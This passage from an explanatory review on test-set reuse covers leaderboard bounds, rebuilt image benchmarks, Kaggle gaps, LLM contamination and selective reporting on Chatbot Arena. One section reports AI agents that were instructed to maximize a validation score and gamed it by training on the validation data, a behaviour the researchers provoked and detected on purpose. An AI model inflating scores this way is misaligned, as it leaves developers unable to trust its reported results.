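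The one-bit replies also make it possible to calculate a useful guarantee. The researchers fixed two limits before each run, 50 submissions and seven improvements, after which the run ended. Consider the model that makes the $j$-th improvement. With the agent's training data and random choices held fixed, that model depends on the validation set only through the positions of the first $j$ improvements among the 50 submissions. The first submission always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat, so only the other $j-1$ positions can vary. The number of possible records is therefore at most

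$$N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}.$$

The description-length bound then applies. If the $j$-th improvement has a permitted failure probability of $\delta_j$, the margin for its score on $n$ validation examples is

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}.$$

The seven values of $\delta_j$ add up to 0.05, so all seven margins hold at once with 95% confidence. For 5,000 validation examples, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement. At the seventh, there are about 14 million possible records (24 bits), and the margin is 4.7 points. If the agent had instead seen exact scores for the first 49 submissions, the description-length bound would give a margin of about 20 points for the last one.

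For classification tasks, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the Chernoff-KL bound narrows the intervals further. The table shows the final model of the one-bit runs for the five tasks scored by accuracy. Each interval is slightly asymmetric, and the margin given is its longer side.

| Task | Validation examples | Final accuracy | Margin, Hoeffding | Margin, Chernoff-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
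| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 94.3% | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 4.7 points | 2.5 points |

Validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0 to 1.9 points, always within the intervals. The intervals are also narrow enough to be useful in practice. When a later model's interval lies entirely above an earlier model's, the improvement is real, even though the agent adapted to the validation set at every step. Few of the guarantees in the previous section are this tight on a test set of ordinary size.

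The guarantee requires that the limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements be set before the run starts, since limits chosen afterward to fit the record would depend on the data. It also requires that the one-bit replies be the agent's only source of information about the validation set. Several of these datasets have been public for years, so the language model behind the agent may have been trained on some of their test examples. The researchers argue that this is unlikely to matter much, because the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model. They acknowledge that only data newer than the language model could settle the question.

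### Agents with the validation data in hand

In another condition, the researchers tried to make the agents overfit. They placed the validation examples and their labels in the agents' workspace and told the agents that their only goal was to maximize the validation score. On some tasks they also made the validation set much smaller (200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels, so that memorizing the examples would raise the score.

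The agents found that the best strategy was to train on the validation data. Some mixed the validation examples into the training set, and others trained a finished model further on them. Each of the 102 checkpoints marked a new best validation score, and at 38 of them that score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Typically the two scores rose together at first, then the validation score kept rising while the holdout score stalled or fell.

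These gains failed the summary test at all 38 checkpoints. At each one, an agent that received a summary of up to 128 tokens and no validation data did not come within 5% of the validation score. The agent also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, a false alarm rate of about 9%. The test needs no new labels, so anyone who has an agent's working record but no second test set could use it as a check.

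The agents' behavior here is contamination rather than adaptive reuse. This condition also differs from the earlier ones in its more aggressive instruction, full access to the examples and, on some tasks, less or noisier data, so it cannot show how the same instruction would have affected agents that saw only scores. In each case, though, the method the agents found required the validation examples themselves, which a developer can withhold by keeping the test set on a separate server.

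## Evidence from benchmarks and competitions reused for years

Controlled experiments are short, and the researchers decide how the tuner behaves. On public benchmarks, thousands of developers have worked with the same test examples, some for more than twenty years, and nobody enforced any rules. We know that many of them broke the independence assumption. The official example code for PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, scores the model on the validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. Fregonara and colleagues report that the developers of BERT and RoBERTa, two well-known language models, also chose their final versions on the same examples they reported results on. Measuring how much this distorts the scores requires examples from the same population that the developers never used.

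### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 of them in the test set. Its creators took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under keywords, and left many suitable pictures unused. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set from these unused pictures. They matched the mix of keywords within each class because the original mix is unusual (the most common airplane keyword is "stealth bomber"). One researcher selected images using the original student annotators' instructions, and another reviewed the choices as the original creators had done. They removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images and ran no classifier on the new images until the set of about 2,000 was complete.

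In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), the group did the same for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check them. Each worker saw a grid of 48 photographs and selected the ones that showed a given class. A photograph's selection frequency is the fraction of workers who select it. The workers also judged some of the original images, so the group could choose ten new photographs per class with about the same distribution of selection frequencies as the originals.

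Every classifier did worse on the new images. The drops were 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance cannot explain them, since the 95% interval for a score on 10,000 new images extends at most one point either way. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and the new accuracy was close to a linear function of the old one:

$$\text{new} = 1.69\cdot\text{old} - 72.7 \ \text{(CIFAR-10)}, \qquad \text{new} = 1.11\cdot\text{old} - 20.2 \ \text{(ImageNet)},$$

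with all accuracies in percent.

With chance ruled out, the drop must come from adaptive overfitting to the old test set, distribution shift, or both. Nobody can tell the two apart from a single classifier's results, but Recht and colleagues tested many classifiers from a decade of research, and the two causes would produce different patterns across them.

Later classifiers led older ones by more on new images than on the original test set. A PyramidNet from 2018 was 4.9 points ahead of an older network, ResNet-110, on the original CIFAR-10 test set and 10.3 points ahead on the new one. If adaptive overfitting had produced much of the later classifiers' progress, their lead would have shrunk on new images, because they build on more rounds of tuning against the original test set.

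A uniformly harder test set would produce a slope above 1 even if newer classifiers were no more robust. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill, both on the scale of the normal distribution. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, each classifier's accuracy $a$ becomes $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(a) - v)$, with the same shift $v$ for all classifiers. The last column below uses a shift of 0.47 for CIFAR-10 and 0.34 for ImageNet, chosen to match the ResNet in each group.

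| Benchmark | Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Accuracy predicted by one shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% (matched) |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.0% (matched) |
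| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.9% |

A single number per benchmark reproduces the drops in accuracy to within about one percentage point, for classifiers as different as random features and a PyramidNet. This pattern is hard to reconcile with overfitting that grew over the years.

The researchers also showed how easily the difficulty of a test set can change. From the same pool of Flickr photographs they assembled three test sets for ImageNet, all with correct labels. They differ only in how often the workers had selected the images:

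| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The hardest and easiest sets differ by about 14 points, roughly the whole range of accuracy among the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

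As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, these comparisons do not rule out that reuse inflated every classifier's score by about the same amount, since that would produce the same ranking and slope.

### Why the new ImageNet photographs were harder

Matching the selection frequencies should have made the new images about as easy as the old ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the remaining drop in accuracy to the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so its measured selection frequency was a noisy estimate of the true one.

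They illustrate the consequence with two piles of coins. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and, to match the piles, keeps only the fair coins that landed heads all ten times. The two groups now have identical records, but each fair coin will land heads only about five times in the next ten flips. Similarly, when a photograph from a pool of mostly poor candidates gets a high selection frequency, the result is probably due in part to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for an original ImageNet image with the same measured frequency, because that image comes from a set already filtered for quality. The same bias makes the best of 1,000 guessers look better than chance.

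In a simplified version of the selection process, the new test set mixes photographs distributed like the ImageNet originals with photographs distributed like the unfiltered Flickr pool. With ten workers per image and one plausible choice of the other settings, 71% are like the originals and 29% are like the Flickr pool. More workers would bring the mixture closer to the original distribution, but no finite number would make it match.

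Recht and colleagues had checked the match and found an average frequency of 73% for the new images and 71% for the old ones. However, they used the same readings that had guided the selection, so the check could not reveal the bias. Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image and found averages of 80.7% for the new images and 85.2% for the old ones. When they repeated the matching on the original readings with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the readings causes part of the drop.

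To estimate how much of the drop remains without the bias, they reweighted the new photographs to match the selection frequencies of the old ones. Using the new readings without correcting for noise, they found that the average drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty readings per image are still noisy, and a standard bias correction called the jackknife reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Fitting a statistical model of the noise gave their final estimate of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

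The correction also lowered the estimated slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. The slope therefore no longer supports the argument that progress on ImageNet translated into even larger progress on new images. Gains still carried over about one for one, which is weaker evidence against growing overfitting.

### The lost MNIST digits

A better comparison would use examples that the benchmark's creators had collected and then set aside. This happened by accident with MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from the NIST collection. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits. They released only 10,000, perhaps because the computers of the time were too slow to handle the full set, and the other 50,000 were lost.

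Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed them from the original NIST files. The published description of the image processing was incomplete, so they adjusted their own version until it reproduced the known training digits almost pixel for pixel, then applied it to the rest. They trained a range of classifiers and compared their errors on the two parts of the test set:

| Classifier | Error on the 10,000 public digits | Error on the 50,000 lost digits |
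|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best of the published models tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Errors were consistently higher on the lost digits, but by less than half a percentage point. The classifiers ranked almost the same on both parts, and the best model on the public digits was also the best on the lost ones. Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to comparing classifiers on the same examples, and conclude that reuse has done far less damage than people feared.

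Even this small difference may not be all overfitting. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels each digit like the most similar training digits and has essentially one setting to tune, so there was little anyone could have adapted to the test set. Its error still rose by 0.24 points, about as much as LeNet-5's, which suggests that the public digits were slightly easier to begin with. They are also not a random sixth of the full set, because half of them are consecutive images by only 48 Census Bureau employees, though Yadav and Bottou point out that these are very clean and contribute little to the error.

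### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's prediction competitions provide this kind of hidden test data by design, in the private part of each test set. Participants do not know which examples belong to it. If the split is random, a submission's public accuracy minus its private accuracy estimates how much it has overfitted the public part.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, made this comparison for 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They examined the 34 that used accuracy as the score most closely. These are the four with the most submissions:

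| Competition | Submissions | Public examples | Private examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 |
| Insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 |
| Product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 |

The researchers plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the line fitted to these points was close to the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal. If participants had overfitted heavily, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off.

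The results of the speech competition were far from the worst case for test-set reuse. If one analyst had seen the scores of 24,263 random classifiers on 3,171 examples with coin-flip labels, the majority vote described earlier would have reached a public accuracy of nearly 99%. The comparison is rough, because real participants saw only their own scores and the leaderboard, and a speech task has more than two labels. Still, among the best tenth of the real submissions, private accuracy was about one point higher than public accuracy.

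In the insurance competition, the top tenth of submissions by public score scored about one point lower on the private part than on the public part. Sampling error alone is an unlikely explanation, because accuracies were around 55% and the standard deviation of a score on 59,657 examples is 0.2 points. Selecting submissions by public score favours lucky ones, but this accounts for at most about 0.4 points of the drop. Mild overfitting is therefore plausible.

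A more sensitive analysis found more signs of adaptive overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the same predictions would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. In three of the four largest competitions, large gaps were more common than expected from random splitting. They were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern adaptive overfitting would produce. But on test sets this large, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. Many participants also use the same software and make similar mistakes, so their gaps are not independent evidence.

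The gap, averaged over all submissions, was between −2 and 2 points in most of the accuracy competitions, and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger positive gaps. In one, about recognizing floor surfaces from robot sensors, the organizers confirmed that the split was not random. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from the brain recordings of only seven people. In each of the other three, either the public or the private part of the test set was small, with 90, 100 and 209 examples respectively.

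Roelofs and colleagues treat these five as outliers, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. That is reasonable for the non-random split, but less clear for the competition with 90 public examples, since adaptive overfitting should be easiest on a tiny public test set. They themselves recommend test sets of at least 10,000 examples. The other 86 competitions used different measures of performance and showed a similar pattern, although the researchers could not calculate error bars for them from Kaggle's data.

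Kaggle participants also have a good reason to avoid overfitting, because the private score determines the prizes. On a public benchmark, researchers usually publish the same score they tune against.

### A test that needs no new data

Most benchmarks have no second, hidden test set. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) introduced a check for overfitting to the test set that needs only the original test images and the classifier. It relies on image classifiers sometimes changing their answer when a photograph is shifted by a few pixels.

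For each image that the classifier gets right, the procedure searches for a shift of up to five pixels that causes an error, and replaces the image with the shifted version if it finds one. It leaves images that the classifier already gets wrong unchanged. The replacements add errors, so the procedure weights each misclassified image by $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of neighbouring images that would be replaced by that image.

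Suppose four shifted versions of a photograph are equally likely in the population. The classifier gets only one of them wrong, and the procedure turns each of the other three into that one. The ordinary test error counts 1 if the test set contains the wrong version and 0 otherwise, which is 1/4 on average. The weighted error counts 1/4 whichever version the test set contains. The two estimates therefore have the same expected value if the classifier is independent of the test set. If developers have tuned the classifier until it gets the version in the test set right, the ordinary error is 0, while the weighted error is still 1/4. A large difference between the two estimates is therefore evidence that the classifier depends on the test set.

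The method was first tried on ImageNet's training images, which any network trained on them depends on. It detected this dependence with 99.9994% confidence when given all 1.27 million images. It detected no dependence on the test images. For the network VGG16, the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no dependence, was at most 0.96. For ResNet-50, the method detected no dependence on the test images even after averaging over 120 separately trained copies.

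The method's failure to detect overfitting to the test images is weak evidence that there was none, because it also failed to detect the dependence on training images when given only about as many of them as there are test images. The researchers acknowledge that their method may not be powerful enough.

### Test questions in the training data

In all of these studies, developers could adapt to test scores but mostly did not train on the test examples. Keeping test examples out of the training data is much harder for language models trained on web crawls.

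One way to look for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and compare scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8k, a public benchmark of arithmetic word problems, with a new set called GSM1k. Some of its results for models in the middle of the range were:

| Model | Accuracy on GSM8k (public) | Accuracy on GSM1k (new) | Drop |
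|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-Math-7B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 10.1 points |
| DeepSeek 67B | 61.5% | 52.2% | 9.3 points |
| Phi-2 | 56.9% | 49.5% | 7.4 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.8% | 51.6% | 2.2 points |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 41.9% | 40.9% | 1.0 point |

With about 1,000 problems in each set, the standard deviation of such a drop is around two points, so chance could explain the drops of Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, but not the others. Harder new problems would lower every model's score, and a single shift in difficulty accounted for the results on CIFAR-10. It does not account for these results, because a shift that fits Llama 2's drop is far too small to explain DeepSeek 67B's. DeepSeek 67B's lead over Llama 2 shrank from 7.7 points on the public problems to 0.6 on the new ones. The paper concludes that several families of models, including Mistral and Phi, had overfitted, while others showed little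 or no sign of it.

The scores alone cannot show how the overfitting happened. A model that memorized the test questions will do worse on new ones, but so may a model that trained on thousands of similar problems and became unusually good at their style. Later comparisons with fresh questions, such as MathArena's, have the same limitation.

When the training data are public, an auditor can look directly for examples shared with the evaluation data. Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, did this for a benchmark used to test predictions of which molecules are active against a given biological target. They found 2,491 inactive molecules with identical two-dimensional structures in both the training and validation data. For one target, ALDH1, they also found 323 pairs of very similar active molecules with one member in each set. A model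 can then score well by memorizing molecular frameworks from the training data.

An audit of 51 drug-discovery datasets, reported in Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards*, found leakage between training and test data and conflicting labels in many of them. These flaws could change which algorithm appeared to work best, whereas the ranking of models barely changed on the rebuilt image benchmarks.

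### Choosing which score to publish

A developer can also exploit a leaderboard without seeing its test data, by submitting several models and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models. Visitors to the site enter a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The paper found that a few providers could privately test several versions of a model before release and withdraw scores they did not like. In the most extreme case, it identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

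This is the bias of reporting only the best result, as with the 1,000 coin-flip classifiers. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied independently by chance, the best score would be about two standard deviations above the versions' true level. With a standard deviation of ten rating points, it would be about twenty points too high.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the paper's conclusions in 2025. It argued that the versions are not equally good, so a provider that picks the best one is partly picking a better model. That is true and reduces the bias, but some bias remains because the version with the highest score will tend to be luckier than the others as well as better. How long this bias lasts depends on the leaderboard. For example, if a published rating rests on 3,000 votes from before the choice and 9,000 from after it, about a quarter of the original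 bias remains, because the later votes are fresh data.

Singh and colleagues also found that some providers received much more data from the Arena than others. In their experiments, even limited extra Arena data improved relative performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a fixed test set of similar questions. This figure does not measure how far any published rating was inflated, because ArenaHard is separate from the leaderboard. But it shows that developers can gain a great deal by adapting a model to the Arena's questions, a gain that may not carry over to other uses.

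### A leaderboard with an open test set

The Therapeutics Data Commons runs 22 leaderboards for predicting how the body absorbs, processes and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic (together abbreviated ADMET). The test sets, including the answers, have been public from the start, so participants can tune on them.

Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, checked the top three models on each leaderboard, ten different models in all. For each, they tried to run the published code, looked for overlap between training and test molecules, and read the paper and code to see how the developers chose the settings. Only three models passed every check and reproduced their reported results. Most of the others failed because the code was missing or would not run. The auditors found direct or indirect leakage of test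 data in three models (MiniMol, GradientBoost and XGBoost).

They also ran an experiment with their own model, which predicts a molecule's properties from a numerical description of its structure. They chose which kinds of description to include and how to set the learning algorithm, once by cross-validation on the training data and once using the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated the scores substantially, and according to Fregonara and colleagues' summary, a single model tuned this way reached the top ranks.

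This fits with Fregonara and colleagues' finding that tuning one architecture on test data and the others on validation data often moved it up the ranking. They used random search, whereas Koleiev and colleagues searched adaptively, adding descriptions one at a time, keeping those that helped, and then using Bayesian optimization.

The audit does not show how many real entries had been tuned on the test set. Its researchers deliberately tuned their own model, and failing code is not evidence of overfitting. Most of them work for Receptor.AI, a company that develops such models, and they present the honest version of their own model as an example of good practice. Even that version depended partly on the test set, because the researchers skipped the second stage of tuning wherever the model already ranked first on the leaderboard, and the ranking depends on test scores.

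### Causes that a drop in score cannot separate

A lower score on new examples may come from adaptive overfitting, a different population, or different labels. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats reuse of test data as a threat to internal validity, which is whether a score is a good estimate for the population behind the test set. External validity is whether results carry over to other data. A rebuilt test set tests both at once and gives a single number, so a lower score alone doesn't show which one failed.

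Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 points of the drop in accuracy between ImageNet and its replication. Some of this may be due to adaptive overfitting, and some to ordinary differences between the photographs. Labelling could also account for part of it, because the judgements depend on who makes them. Recht and colleagues' workers selected the original ImageNet images 71% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues' workers did the same task and selected them 85% of the time, but they were paid about twice as much and were accepted only if they had a good record.

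New measurements cannot remove another difference between the original and new images. The original images passed screening by two groups of workers, one when ImageNet was built and another years later, when Recht and colleagues measured them again. The new images passed only the later group. If the two groups understood a class such as "throne" slightly differently, the original images fit both interpretations and are probably clearer examples.

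Random splits like Kaggle's remove such differences in population and labelling, but Kaggle competitions last months rather than decades. MNIST has a nearly random split and has been reused for 25 years. Its whole gap is a fraction of a percentage point, but the task is very easy for modern classifiers. To get similar evidence from a harder benchmark, its creators would have to set aside a random part of the test set at the beginning and keep it hidden for years. Recht and colleagues looked for such a hidden part of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet before rebuilding the test sets, but knew of none.

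## Explanations for the gap between theory and practice

Reusing a test set can, in the worst case, make its scores badly misleading, but the Kaggle competitions and the rebuilt image benchmarks showed little adaptive overfitting. The worst-case proofs are correct, so ordinary benchmarks must differ from the cases that attain the bounds. Researchers have proposed four differences: models resemble one another, tasks have many classes, developers use little of the information in the scores, and successful models have short descriptions.

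### Models that make the same mistakes

The union bound adds up the failure probabilities of all classifiers, which overstates the total risk when the same test set can give misleading results for more than one of them. If two classifiers are right and wrong on nearly the same inputs, a test set that makes one look two points too good will make the other look about two points too good as well, so testing the second adds little to the risk of a misleading result.

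*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines the similarity of two classifiers as the probability that both are right or both are wrong on a new example. Across 66 ImageNet models, the average similarity was 0.85. It would have been 0.62 if the models had kept their error rates but made their mistakes independently.

Their bound uses a set of reference classifiers. Every classifier under test must have one reference that is at least as accurate and one that is at most as accurate, each with a similarity to it of at least $\eta$. If the smallest such set has $N_\eta$ members, then for $k$ classifiers fixed in advance,

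$$\Pr\big(\text{some test error is off by } t \text{ or more}\big) \le 2N_\eta e^{-nt^2/2} + 2k\,e^{-\frac{nt}{4}\ln\left(1+\frac{t}{4(1-\eta)}\right)}.$$

The term with $N_\eta$ accounts for the references. The term with $k$ accounts for the chance that a classifier's test error differs greatly from that of its references, and this chance becomes tiny as $\eta$ approaches 1.

For ImageNet the formula is too loose to help. With 50,000 test images and a margin of one point, the $N_\eta$ term is already 0.16 for a single reference, so the bound cannot give 95% confidence. Mania and colleagues therefore computed the probabilities numerically. If every model has a population accuracy of 75.6%, the ordinary union bound lets a developer test 257,397 fixed models at that margin and confidence. If every pair of models also has a similarity of at least 0.85, the number is about four times as large.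 This gain is modest because the number of models a test set can support grows exponentially with its size, so about 5,000 more test images (10%) would have the same effect.

The same 50,000 images could support far more models, about 100 million, if every model gets the easy images right and models err independently on the rest. To match the measured accuracy and similarity, 65% of the images must be easy, and each model must miss about 69% of the others. Real models do not fit this assumption exactly, since all 66 were wrong on the same 4.7% of the images. Mania and colleagues argue that this extra agreement probably makes the true number of models even higher, but Arora and Zhang (2021) object in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that the independence assumption is difficult to verify.

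These figures apply to models fixed in advance. For adaptive reuse, Mania and colleagues apply their bound to the whole tree of classifiers that a developer might build. After the developer has seen 1,000 exact scores on 50,000 examples, the description-length bound gives a margin of 33 points, and the bound from Mania and colleagues can lower it to 17. But this requires every classifier in the tree to have reference classifiers that agree with it on 99.98% of inputs, and nobody can inspect the whole tree to check.

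High similarity does not prevent an attack either. The random routers described earlier send each question to one of two language models by coin flip. If exactly one of the two models is right on 30% of the questions, any two routers have a similarity of 0.85, the same as the ImageNet average. A majority vote over 1,000 such routers, using their exact scores on 10,000 questions, would still gain about 5.3 points, roughly half the gain without this similarity.

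### Tasks with many classes

Ruling out one label reveals the correct one in a two-class task but leaves 999 possibilities in a task with 1,000 classes. Test scores also reveal less about the labels when there are more classes. A classifier that guesses among $m$ equally common classes is right with probability $1/m$, so its accuracy on $n$ test examples has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{mn}$ when $m$ is large, compared with $1/(2\sqrt n)$ for two classes.

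Feldman and colleagues prove what this means for an analyst who starts with no knowledge of the labels and so has a population accuracy of $1/m$. After $k$ exact scores, the analyst's test accuracy exceeds $1/m$ by less than

$$2\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{b}{nm}},\ \frac{b}{n}\right\}, \qquad b = k\ln(n+1)+\ln(1/\delta),$$

except with probability $\delta$. The proof counts possible score records, as the description-length bound does, but it uses a Chernoff bound that takes the low accuracy of guessing into account. After 100 exact scores on 50,000 examples, the limit is 4.3 points for 1,000 classes. The description-length bound, which ignores the number of classes, allows 10.4.

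For the lower bound, a weighted vote gains at least order $\sqrt{k/(m^2n)}$. In simulations, the number of scores needed to reach a given gain grew roughly as $m^{1.2}$ to $m^{1.3}$. With two classes ($m=2$), the upper bound is of order $\sqrt{k\log(n)/n}$ and the lower bound is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, the same rate as the ordinary majority vote. The number of classes therefore gives no protection in two-class problems such as spam filtering or yes-or-no medical tests.

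The upper bound assumes an ignorant analyst, but developers usually have a good classifier already. To see how much this matters, Feldman and colleagues attacked the ImageNet test set with the help of a network that was right on 75.1% of the images:

| How the attack used the network's predictions | Gain after 5,200 scores |
|---|---|
| As a starting guess over all 1,000 classes | 0.42 points |
| The same, but changing only the 10,000 least certain images | 1.44 points |
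| Choosing only between the network's top two classes on those images | 3.0 points |

The right class was among the network's top two for 85.3% of all images, so the attacker could treat a task with 1,000 classes as nearly binary. The gain was still well below the ten points that a majority vote would achieve with 5,200 scores on 50,000 coin-flip labels. Feldman and colleagues add that a developer is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident.

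The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because tasks with two classes also show little overfitting. The AI agents that tuned models on film reviews had only two labels to predict, and their validation and holdout scores stayed close.

### Developers who use little of the feedback

As Allouah and Duchi recount, Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers in effect follow the Ladder algorithm when they respond mainly to convincing improvements over the previous best. If a field tests 1,000 models on 50,000 examples and reacts only to the 20 that set a record, the guaranteed margin of error is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 33 if it reacts to every exact score.

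The AI agents did as well with one-bit replies as with exact scores. This shows that developers could exercise this restraint without doing worse, but not that human researchers do exercise it. A researcher who reads that a method came within 0.1 points of the record may well build on it, although the Ladder would have hidden that score.

Researchers must also limit their use of test feedback as a community, not just individually. If they all follow the same public record, the total feedback is only the history of that record. It is much larger if thousands of developers each follow their own private best, as it is when one competitor opens several accounts on a Ladder leaderboard.

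Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, model restraint more generally, as limited memory. An analyst's knowledge is a state $h$, a list of numbers that changes with every answer $a$ according to a rule $\psi$. The next question depends only on the state. They call an analyst progressive if, for some $\lambda$ below 1,

$$\|\psi(h,a)-\psi(h',a)\| \le \lambda\,\|h-h'\|.$$

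Suppose two analysts remember an old result differently but receive the same answers from then on. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the difference between their states shrinks to 1% of its original size after 44 rounds. The proof assumes that the state has finite precision, so a small enough difference disappears entirely, and the analyst behaves almost as if only the most recent answers existed. The error after $k$ questions is then of order

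$$\sqrt{\frac{R(\lambda)\log k}{n}}, \qquad R(\lambda) = \frac{\ln(1/(1-\lambda))}{\ln(1/\lambda)},$$

apart from constants and further logarithmic factors. The factor $R$ is 1 for $\lambda = 0.5$, about 22 for 0.9 and about 460 for 0.99. At $\lambda = 1-1/k$ the bound returns to the fully adaptive rate of $\sqrt{k/n}$.

Conservative analysts, by contrast, give each new answer less weight than the one before. Their error also grows only logarithmically with the number of questions if the weights fall by a constant factor per round. Both theorems show that a suitable procedure for answering the questions exists, so they do not directly cover a leaderboard that publishes raw scores.

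Some algorithms fit these definitions, including gradient descent in certain settings, but Zrnic and Hardt do not measure $\lambda$ for human researchers. Arora and Zhang consider the idea that researchers forget to be a sociological hypothesis that seems impossible to test. There is also evidence against it, since papers and code do not fade as memories do. For example, ResNet and DenseNet, two successful ImageNet designs, reused the data preparation and testing procedure of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

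### Models with short descriptions

A developer may receive a million bits of feedback from the test set but use only a few hundred. Arora and Zhang therefore count the bits needed to describe the final model, rather than the bits of feedback. The description is written for an imaginary referee who knows everything that was known when the test set was created and nothing discovered since. They name the method after Rip van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years.

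The referee must be able to use the description and the training data to train a model that matches the claimed result. How the referee turns a description into a model cannot depend on a test set that did not yet exist, so a description-length bound applies, where $b$ is the number of bits in the description.

A description may include the instruction "train with momentum 0.9" because momentum, a standard way to smooth the steps of training, is older than ImageNet. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, appeared after the test set, and researchers may have adopted it because it scored well there. The description must therefore spell out its formula instead of just naming the technique. Arora and Zhang draw the formula as a graph with 12 nodes and 12 arrows, which takes 60 bits for the arrows and 33 for the meaning of the nodes, or roughly 100 in all. They count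 English text at one bit per character.

They estimate 426 bits for ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images its top-5 error was 4.49%, meaning that the right class was missing from its five best guesses that often. The upper limit on the population error is the value of $p$ that solves

$$p = \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\; p(1-p)\,\big(b+\log_2(C/\delta)\big)}{n}},$$

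where $\hat p$ is the observed error and $C = 5{,}000$ is the longest description allowed. With $\delta = 0.05$, the last bracket is $426 + 16.6 = 442.6$. Starting from $p = 0.5$, the right-hand side gives 10.0%. Putting 10.0% back in gives 7.8%, then 7.5%, and the values settle at 7.39%.

| Model | Top-5 error | Referee knows AlexNet | Referee does not know AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 bits, limit 7.39% | 729 bits, limit 8.49% |
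| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 bits, limit 8.08% | 741 bits, limit 9.55% |

Which column applies depends on how the classifier was developed. AlexNet's developers designed it using the 2010 version of ImageNet and submitted their paper before the 2012 contest began, so the classifier may be independent of the 2012 test data.

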